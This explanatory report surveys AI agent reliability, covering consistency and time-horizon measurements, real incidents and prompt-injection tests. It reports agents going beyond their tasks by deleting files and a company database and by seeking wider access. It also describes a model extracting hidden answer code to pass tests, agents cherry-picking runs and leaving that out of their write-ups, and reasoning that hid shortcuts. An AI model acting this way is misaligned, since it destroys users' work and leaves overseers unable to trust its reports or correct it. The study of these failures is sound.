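The consistency formula may explain part of the weak trend. If a model used to fail a task every time and now solves it in three runs out of five, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, although it has improved. Low consistency can therefore be a sign that an agent has only partly mastered its tasks. It is still a good reason not to let the agent do them unsupervised, because a business will discover constant failure on the first trial, whereas an agent that works three times in five may pass the trial and fail afterwards.

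In robustness tests, most agents handled failing tools and altered data formats well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This may be because a failed tool returns an error, which prompts the agent to try again, while a misunderstood request gives no sign that anything is wrong. The effect of wording varied widely between models and was generally a little smaller for the newest ones.

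Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. An agent's confidence may therefore be about right on average but give little help in identifying which tasks it got wrong. This weakens the case for a popular plan for supervising agents, in which they finish the work they are sure of and pass the rest to a person.

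On safety, newer models broke fewer of τ-bench's rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. These results depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as a violation, which may be unreliable.

The study covers models as recent as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so its scores are out of date for anyone choosing an agent today. *DMAIC-Bench* includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, but it measures only repeated success on one type of work.

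### How long a task an agent can manage

METR's five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 belongs to a series that measures the length of tasks an agent can complete by how long they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of software tasks, then runs an agent six times on each. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time humans took, and finds the task lengths at which this chance is 50% and 80%.

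For GPT-5, which METR tested in August 2025, the length was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success. At 80% it was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread that quotes METR's report. The shape of the curve explains the large difference. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% length and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When b is 1, the 80% length is exactly a quarter of the 50% length. GPT-5's figures imply a b of about 0.8, a slightly gentler slope, so that its 80% length is less than a fifth. If the same curve held all the way to 99% success, GPT-5's tasks would have to be as short as half a minute.

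That last number is too uncertain to take literally. METR does not publish 99% estimates, which would require many more very short tasks and would be distorted by a few broken ones. The curve also fits poorly at some task lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks go from 2 to 30 minutes of human time. GPT-5's 80% length lies in that range, where a small change in the success rate could change the estimate a lot.

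The 50% length is based on average success across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on any one task may be much higher or lower than 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It could therefore do about two-thirds of them at least once but only about one-third every time. The 80% length is also an average and may include tasks that the agent never gets right.

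The lengths have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the figure for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The uncertainty has grown too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite has few tasks long enough to challenge it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

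METR (2026) began measuring a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model changed greatly depending on whether such runs counted as successes.

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that plausible errors in them could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth rate is much more certain, and changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. METR reports very similar growth at 50% and 80% success. The tasks that agents can do fairly dependably are thus getting longer, but the longest tasks they can sometimes do are still several times longer.

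In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also write in the paper's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Data from inside AI companies give far shorter times at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own research work with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' figures are roughly 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR. When Naam compared figures for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

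The rest is probably due to the difference between test tasks and ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a company's employees rely on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

### Will capability make reliability redundant?

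Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers need to do more than keep making agents more capable. They agree that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but they note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

The objection is somewhat stronger than their reply allows, because on tasks that have become easy for agents, high accuracy brings consistency well before it reaches 100%. If runs are independent, an agent that averages 90% has a pass^5 of at least 59%, however its failures are spread across tasks. For an agent that averages 99.9%, the minimum is 99.5%.

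An agent's accuracy doesn't measure how much harm its mistakes do. An agent that handles 1,000 emails a day with 99.9% accuracy still makes about one mistake a day, and its accuracy is the same whether that mistake is a clumsy greeting or a confidential file sent to the wrong person. The 99.9% also applies only to the test conditions. An agent that does well with a benchmark's exact wording may do worse when customers word their requests differently.

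People also tend to give a better agent harder work. GPT-5 completed some tasks only sometimes, and a more capable successor is similarly unreliable on harder ones. A user who always works near the limit of an agent's ability may see little improvement in reliability from one model to the next, even though the newer model completes the older tasks reliably.

### Are two benchmarks enough?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and products such as Claude Code might have produced different results. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

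The objection affects some findings more than others. *DMAIC-Bench* and METR's results for GPT-5 also show agents failing at tasks they have previously solved, on quite different work, so that finding seems secure. The claim that reliability has improved only slightly over two years comes from just two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, which show different amounts of improvement, so results from a third could easily change that conclusion.

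Faulty benchmark tasks can also distort reliability measurements. In the original τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 verified tasks, accuracy was significantly higher on the verified tasks, and predictability and safety improved for almost all agents. Calibration improved the most. An agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

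Faulty answer keys exaggerate failure, and anyone reading an old τ-bench score should allow for that. But they cannot explain the low consistency, which did not reliably improve on the verified tasks. An agent graded against a wrong key usually fails every run, and five failures out of five count as perfectly consistent, so these errors can make an agent look more consistent than it is.

### Why a theorem can be safer than a mailbox

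AI systems can now prove famous theorems, but that does not mean they can manage someone's email, because the two jobs place very different demands on an agent.

A mathematician can ask an agent for a proof in a formal language, in which a computer program checks every step. A failed attempt uses some computing time, and the agent can try again until a proof passes. The relevant measure is therefore pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one valid proof.

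The mathematical agent is very useful even though it fails at 99 attempts in 100, but an agent managing a mailbox needs to get every message right. If it handles 99% of messages correctly, it has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 of them without a mistake.

No program can reliably check the email agent's work before it takes effect. Suppose the owner asks the agent to decline an invitation politely, and it tells the right person, in faultless prose, that the owner would love to come next year. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the owner wants, which may not be written down. A scaffold can prevent some errors by blocking messages to unknown addresses or holding each message for an hour before sending it, but neither measure would stop this message.

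Automatic checking also affects what agents learn to do well. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this to rapid progress in coding and mathematics. Models did less well on METR's new tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a similar result from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for its employees on real tasks from its own work.

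An automatic check can catch errors only in what it covers. A proof checker examines the whole argument, but people still have to confirm that the agent proved the statement they meant. Software tests examine only some of what a program does, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that a model can pass them without doing the work. Coding agents therefore have better checks than email agents but worse ones than mathematical agents.

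A person can do the missing check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. An owner who reads the email agent's drafts can quickly delete the promise about next year. If the agent sends messages on its own, the recipient may be the first to notice the mistake.

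## Failures in use

Agents in real use have deleted people's work, taken a business offline and sent false information to the police, whereas nobody loses money when an agent in the τ-bench test refunds the wrong amount. Published cases can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happens, but most of the detail tends to come from the person who suffered the loss or the company that built the agent.

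### Four kinds of failure

The examples below all use an invented retailer's refund agent.

| Kind of failure | Definition | How the refund agent might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive side effect | An action meant to carry out the task damages something else | It merges two duplicate customer records and erases the customer's purchase history |
| Going beyond the task | The agent takes an action that the task did not call for | It issues the refund and then closes the customer's account |
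| Error with money or facts | The task called for the action, but an amount or a statement is wrong | It refunds $500 instead of $50 |
| Obeying planted text | The agent treats an outsider's text as an instruction | A line in an email tells it to pay the refund into a stranger's account, and it does |

Asking whether the user would have objected if everything had gone as planned helps distinguish a side effect from an action beyond the task. Nobody would object to a clean merge of two duplicate records, so harm from a faulty merge is a side effect. A customer who only wanted a refund would object to losing the account even if the agent closed it correctly, so closing it goes beyond the task. In an error of money or fact, the agent does the right kind of thing but gets the content wrong. Such errors are easy to overlook because a mistaken $500 refund looks like any other refund, whereas a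 missing folder is noticeable.

Planted text can cause any of these kinds of damage. It is a separate category because an attacker chooses the damage and can keep trying until an attempt works.

Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia Police Department, one of a series of incidents involving government websites. The basic fact seems reliable, since a company has little reason to invent such a story about its own product. Whether Claude also went beyond its task depends on what it was asked to do.

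### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the project analysed historical stock-options data and that the agent completed most of its repairs to the software successfully. One of its jobs was to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project for testing. According to Cross, the developer had told the agent to modify only the copy.

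*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to another place on the disk. The new script left the junctions intact but followed them and erased the working project they led to.

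This was a destructive side effect of replacing an old copy, which normally involves deleting it. The instruction to leave the original alone would not have prevented the damage, because the script reached the original through folders that appeared to be part of the copy.

The script also damaged the folder that held the project's Git history, the record of earlier versions that programmers use to undo mistakes. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository, and SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable. After the script had finished, the agent reported the damage in a message that translates as "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

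The developer got the exact figure by taking the 55,550 deletions listed in the script's log, subtracting 7,332 attributed to the old mirror, and assigning the rest to the live project. The explanation is plausible because junctions do work this way, but the developer is the only source for the size of the loss, and nobody has independently confirmed it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the Reddit post has since disappeared.

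Other developers have reported that agents deleted the wrong files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a user's home directory, the folder that holds a person's own files, for a temporary backup and deleted it. Another developer lost a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion, according to *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also in Tom's Hardware.

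### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and customers. In April 2026 it gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the agent deleted the company's entire database in nine seconds. According to Cross, the agent had been troubleshooting a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a token, a digital key to the company's infrastructure. Cross also reports that the deletion destroyed the backups.

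The agent went beyond its task when it deleted PocketOS's live database. It later wrote that it had done so to "fix" a credential mismatch and added, "you never asked me to delete anything". Its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, but this rule was only text in the model's context, and the token worked whether or not the model followed it. A token that could not delete the database would have protected PocketOS better.

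The outage lasted 30 hours over a weekend, and rental businesses lost access to their bookings and customer records. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said three months of reservations were gone. The company recovered its data two days later, but Mallett does not report how.

There is little doubt that the outage happened, because Crane is a named founder and his own customers would have noticed it. The reason for the deletion is less certain, because it comes from what Crane called the agent's "written confession". A model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation from the text in its context, which may not be what caused the action. The agent could reread its rules to check which ones it had broken, but its account of why it broke them is much weaker evidence.

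Mallett wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor; Anthropic supplied only the model. This is an easy mistake when one company's agent runs on another's model, and it could lead a customer to complain to the wrong company.

In this case the agent went beyond its task after running into an obstacle, and Anthropic has described a similar incident among its own staff. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of permission prompts, blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. On another occasion, an employee wanted read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. Anthropic chose these examples to show the classifier working,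 so they don't show how often it fails, but they are good evidence that the company's models still attempt such things.

The most serious known case of agents going beyond their task happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because this occurred in testing and not in a consumer product, it is weak evidence about the risks of using a shopping or email agent.

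### William Baude's lecture notes

Baude made a routine request to Claude to renumber old lecture notes. IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the screenshot he posted on 6 November. In it, Claude wrote that it had accidentally deleted the final syllabus for autumn 2026 and all the numbered class notes from 2023 in the top-level folder. It had also found an incorrect page reference but had not managed to correct the notes.

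According to IT之家, Claude reported the deletion before Baude noticed it. Claude said it had not yet tried to repair the damage, and asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted it to try to recover them.

This case is better evidence than a deleted post because it rests on a named professor's public statement and a screenshot, but neither explains why Claude deleted the files. Claude may have been replacing old files with corrected ones and removed the wrong set, which would make the deletion a side effect, or it may have started tidying up the folder, which would go beyond the task. It is also unknown whether Claude asked permission before deleting anything.

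A backup gives little protection against an agent that can also delete the backup. Baude recovered his files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions. The developer in the September case also had a record of earlier versions, but it was inside the project folder, where the agent's script could damage it.

### A study of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of file damage by AI agents from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from issues on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The study left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

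Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm done by an agent, 49 demonstrate how an attacker could cause harm, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its labels.

The reported failures were traced to the model, the scaffold and the user's review of the agent's actions. Many had more than one cause, so the figures below overlap.

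| Cause | Reports | Share of 290 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: wrong action | 130 | 45% | Deleting files when asked to archive them |
| Model: instructions not followed | 56 | 19% | Skipping a rule the agent had acknowledged |
| Model: planted text | 21 | 7% | Sending secrets to an attacker |
| Scaffold: failed safeguard | 147 | 51% | Blocking one way to delete a file and leaving another open |
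| Scaffold: rigid permissions | 130 | 45% | Allowing every change inside the project folder |
| User review: automatic approval | 80 | 28% | Running with permission prompts switched off |
| User review: uninformative prompt | 31 | 11% | Showing a command that hides what it will do |

The model contributed to 168 reports and the scaffold to 218. Zhong and colleagues found that safeguards which inspect the wording of a command cannot cover every case, because many different commands can have the same effect. For example, a scaffold may block the agent's built-in tool for deleting files but still let it run a command that deletes them. If the developer blocks that command too, the agent can write a short program that deletes the files.

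Strict safeguards can also fail when they get in the way of legitimate work. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In 28 reports, the scaffold had dropped an instruction from the context window when it summarised a long session. A more capable model alone would not fix this, since no model can follow an instruction it no longer receives.

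Problems with user review played a part in 105 reports, or 36%. In 80, the agent acted without anyone approving each action, often because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session (approval fatigue). In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide sensibly. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever that file contains. The clean-up script in the September case would probably have looked just as harmless. Some users had no practical way to judge what they were approving, so it would be unfair to attribute all 105 reports to carelessness.

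Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% was easy to reverse. Where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. The agent acknowledged what it had done in the September, PocketOS and Baude cases, but news coverage may overstate how often agents report their own mistakes, because confessions are newsworthy.

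Zhong and colleagues also built a remedy, a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They therefore have an interest in finding existing safeguards inadequate, though their examples support the point well enough. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. YoloFS covers only files on the user's own computer. It would not bring back an email or restore a database on a remote server, such as the one PocketOS lost.

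### Instructions planted by others

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a model receives the user's request, the scaffold's rules and the results of tool calls as one continuous text. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotel reviews, one of which contains an instruction for AI agents to forward the reader's latest emails. A person would find that strange and ignore it, but the agent may forward the emails.

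The harm this does depends on what the agent can access. An agent that can only read reviews may give bad advice, but one that is also connected to a mailbox could leak private correspondence. Zhong and colleagues collected 21 reports of prompt injection, in which the planted text was in places such as project files, GitHub issues and web pages. Some attacks leaked secrets, and some gave the attacker lasting access to the computer.

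Developers can train models to resist planted text, scan incoming material for suspicious instructions, and check the agent's actions against what the user wanted. Few people responsible for security expect these measures to remove the problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because language models do not firmly separate instructions from data. The same month, OpenAI compared it to scams aimed at people and said a complete solution was unlikely. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode, which uses all of these defences, "does not eliminate risk".

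The best results so far come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. In July 2026 the testers tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, auto mode | None |
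| The latest Claude models in Claude Code, without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access mode | 19.03% |

In Codex, automatic review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42 out of 720. In Claude Code, the unprotected models already resisted almost every attack, so the test can't show how much protection auto mode adds.

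Zero successes in 720 attempts is an impressive result, but if the attempts were independent, it would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Ten attempts at the same scenario probably tend to end the same way, however, and if each scenario counts only once, the limit rises to about 4%.

There are also reasons for caution in comparing the companies. Anthropic paid for the test and published the result. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic and developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so none of the tested models had an obvious advantage. But both products used a browser connection that the testers built, which left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. Both companies now have newer models.

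Real attackers can adapt to the system they face. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode's classifier with artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses, it missed 12% of them, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks covered a wider range of failures than prompt injection, and Anthropic warns that they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Still, the results suggest that a perfect score against a fixed set of attacks may not last.

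An attacker usually needs only one success, so the relevant measure for attacks is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. At a success rate of 5.83% per attempt, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in twelve independent attempts. A rate that seems low for a single web page can therefore be too high for an agent that reads hundreds of pages a week and has access to its owner's bank account.

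### Why no failure rate follows from these cases

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, and no developer publishes both figures. A collection of reports provides neither, because many failures go unreported. The three quantities are related as follows:

number of reports = number of runs × failure rate × share of failures that people report

The 158 incidents of confirmed harm are equally consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of a hundred, because we don't know what share of failures people reported. For illustration, assume that agents completed a billion runs over the same period. If one run in 10,000 did damage, there were 100,000 failures and people reported about one in 630. If one run in a million did damage, there were 1,000 failures and people reported about one in six.

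The share of failures that people report also varies with the kind of failure. People are more likely to report a dramatic loss, such as 48,000 files in under two minutes, and journalists are more likely to cover it. Hardly anyone posts about an agent that put the wrong date in a spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet's owner may never notice. However, embarrassment probably stops some people from reporting dramatic losses. SC Media UK reports that Reddit users criticised the developer in the September case for having no remote backup, and such reactions may discourage others from coming forward.

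For the same reason, the number of reports about each product does not show which products are safer. Zhong and colleagues collected 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Microsoft's Copilot, but the difference could come from how many people use each product, what they use it for or where they complain.

The reports also cannot show how much automatic approval adds to the danger without comparable figures for runs that went well. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reported failures, but Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. If that share applied to all the products in the study, automatic approval would be barely more common among the failures than in ordinary use. It may not apply, because the figures cover different products and periods, and people may switch off prompts more often for low-risk work.

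Developers could measure failures better with their own logs. Anthropic has published rates of serious harm, but only for sessions that its safety system had flagged, so they don't apply to ordinary use. Even complete logs would miss some failures, because a log can record that an agent deleted a file without recording that somebody needed it. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell when users became aware of the harm, users found out only later in 10% and remained unaware in 8%.

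## What makes an agent appear competent

An agent's apparent competence is the ability a reasonable user would infer from what the agent shows. A reasonable user takes ordinary care but cannot inspect the model or redo the work, and usually sees a closing message, some finished files and the agent's earlier work. A professor who reads "All twelve files are renumbered" above a tidy list of changes has good reason to believe it, because a colleague who wrote that would almost certainly have renumbered them.

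How far the message supports that belief depends on how often the agent writes the same thing after failing. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share p of its tasks and always reports success when it does. It also reports success after a share f of its failures. The chance that a reported success is real is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks and always reports success when it does. If it also reports success after one in ten of its failures, a reported success is real 98% of the time. If it does so after half of its failures, the figure is 89%. If it does so after every failure, the figure is 80%, and the report gives the user no new information. The user reads the same message in all three cases. Polished documents, demonstrations and apologies have the same weakness, since an agent can produce them whether or not its work is sound.

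### The agent's account of its own work

An agent's closing message is model output like any other, and it ends the task whether or not it is true. Training can make this problem worse if a grader rewards work that looks complete and misses some of the faults, because an overstated report then sometimes gets the same reward as a finished job.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) measured some false reports directly. OpenAI removed the charts from questions about them and checked whether its models would answer anyway. The older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 87% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, an automatic monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive, a category that included false claims about which tools the model had used. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the comparison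 shows that developers can reduce false reports a good deal.

Results are easier to overstate when the work is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way of training language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and for out-of-scope gains. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

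The agents' write-ups gave a much better impression. When their methods stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the scores that were good by chance. This can raise a score a lot. If a method has no effect and its scores are normally distributed around the old average, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. In its own record, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them.

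Both write-ups also explained the new methods at length, though the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. This makes them harder to catch than a plain lie, because a reader can check every sentence and still be misled. Epoch's researchers found the omissions by examining the runs, which few users could do.

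Newer models behaved similarly. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human technique, which it had probably seen in training. It searched for the technique by name while working, but did not mention it in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to the score.

This was a single, exceptionally hard task, so it can't show how often agents overstate their results in ordinary work. Owen and Bye also leave open whether the agents were deliberately cheating, confused or merely incoherent. The cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether to rely on a write-up. In everyday use, too, the agent did not acknowledge the harm in most of Zhong and colleagues' file-damage reports where its reaction was known.

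### Can the written reasoning be trusted instead?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Developers check this text for misconduct, and OpenAI's monitor for deceptive responses relied on it. A user who doubts an agent's summary might also read the reasoning, because the model is more likely to mention a shortcut there than in the summary. But training can cause a model to stop mentioning shortcuts while it continues to take them.

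Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair measure of how many more shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

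Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made it stop mentioning them in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

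A model's reasoning may become misleading even without a penalty aimed at the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models learned to take shortcuts during training. Some of the experiments added a common penalty that keeps a model's output close to what it would have written before training. Those models also learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty may have preserved the wording of an honest attempt after the models stopped making one.

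Both results come from small experiments, and neither measured the accuracy of a model's final report to its user. Still, they weaken the case for being reassured by a model's written reasoning. If a monitor finds fewer shortcuts, the model may be taking fewer or only mentioning fewer, and OpenAI's figure of 2.1% has the same ambiguity. Inspecting the files, payments or test results avoids this problem but takes more time.

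### Expecting a clever agent to manage simple jobs

People can overestimate an agent even when it reports its work accurately. Someone who has watched an agent repair a complicated program will expect it to be able to renumber a few pages. That inference is sound for people, whose abilities tend to go together. But language models acquire their abilities differently, and a task that people find trivial may depend on something the model does badly, such as telling an old draft from a final version.

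Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They told participants whether a person or a language model had answered one question correctly, and asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected nearly 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. Participants predicted other people's answers quite well, but models' answers much less well. The researchers used these judgements to work out which questions people would give to a model. Where mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse on those questions than smaller ones, because people trusted the larger models with questions that those models got wrong.

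In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux found a likely reason. In their laboratory experiments, people judged an AI system by how hard each task would be for a human. They treated success on a task that humans find hard, or failure on one that humans find easy, as strong evidence of the system's general ability. As a result, people can trust a system too little as well as too much. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, unhelpful answers damaged users' trust more when they didn't resemble what a person might say, although both kinds of answer were equally uninformative about the system's quality.

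Vafa and colleagues likewise found that wrong answers changed people's expectations more than right ones did. This should protect users somewhat, since a single silly mistake can undo much misplaced confidence. But it only helps when users see the mistakes, and they see few when an agent works unattended and reports success.

Both studies used question-answering systems that companies have since replaced. This matters less because the studies measured how people judge AI systems, rather than how well the systems perform. But people's habits of judgement could have changed as more of them gained experience with AI. Repeating the experiments with agents would be useful, particularly if people could watch an agent work before predicting what it would do next.

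Current models still combine abilities in ways that would be odd in a person. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models now win more than 90% of their games of *Slay the Spire*, a hard strategy video game, at its basic difficulty. But when Epoch tried models on its own work, including drafting short research articles, none met its standard. Many competent office workers would do better at the articles than at the game.

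Users can misjudge an agent even without generalising from hard tasks to easy ones, because an agent that handled a request correctly yesterday may fail at the identical request today. Competent people show nothing close to the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured in agents, so ordinary experience gives users little reason to expect it.

### Polished work

When a person writes a report with clear headings, precise figures and a list of sources, the polish is modest evidence of quality, because people who take care over presentation have often taken care over the content. A language model produces polish with little extra effort, and as readily when its figures are wrong as when they are right. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent can express confidence and warmth regardless of its demonstrated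 competence, and that users may rely on errors it states confidently. A fluent explanation can also make people more willing to accept a recommendation, even if it doesn't reveal what the recommendation was based on.

In research, good presentation can hide weak substance. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents did all the engineering needed to investigate unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A manager who could judge only whether the code ran and the paper looked complete might have accepted them.

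Epoch tested models on its own work and graded them against lists of what a good result should contain. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A chart or an article that meets two-thirds of the requirements can look finished. When a human colleague's work is one-third short, it often has a missing section or comes with a note asking for another day, but a model can fill the gap with plausible text.

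### Scores and demonstrations

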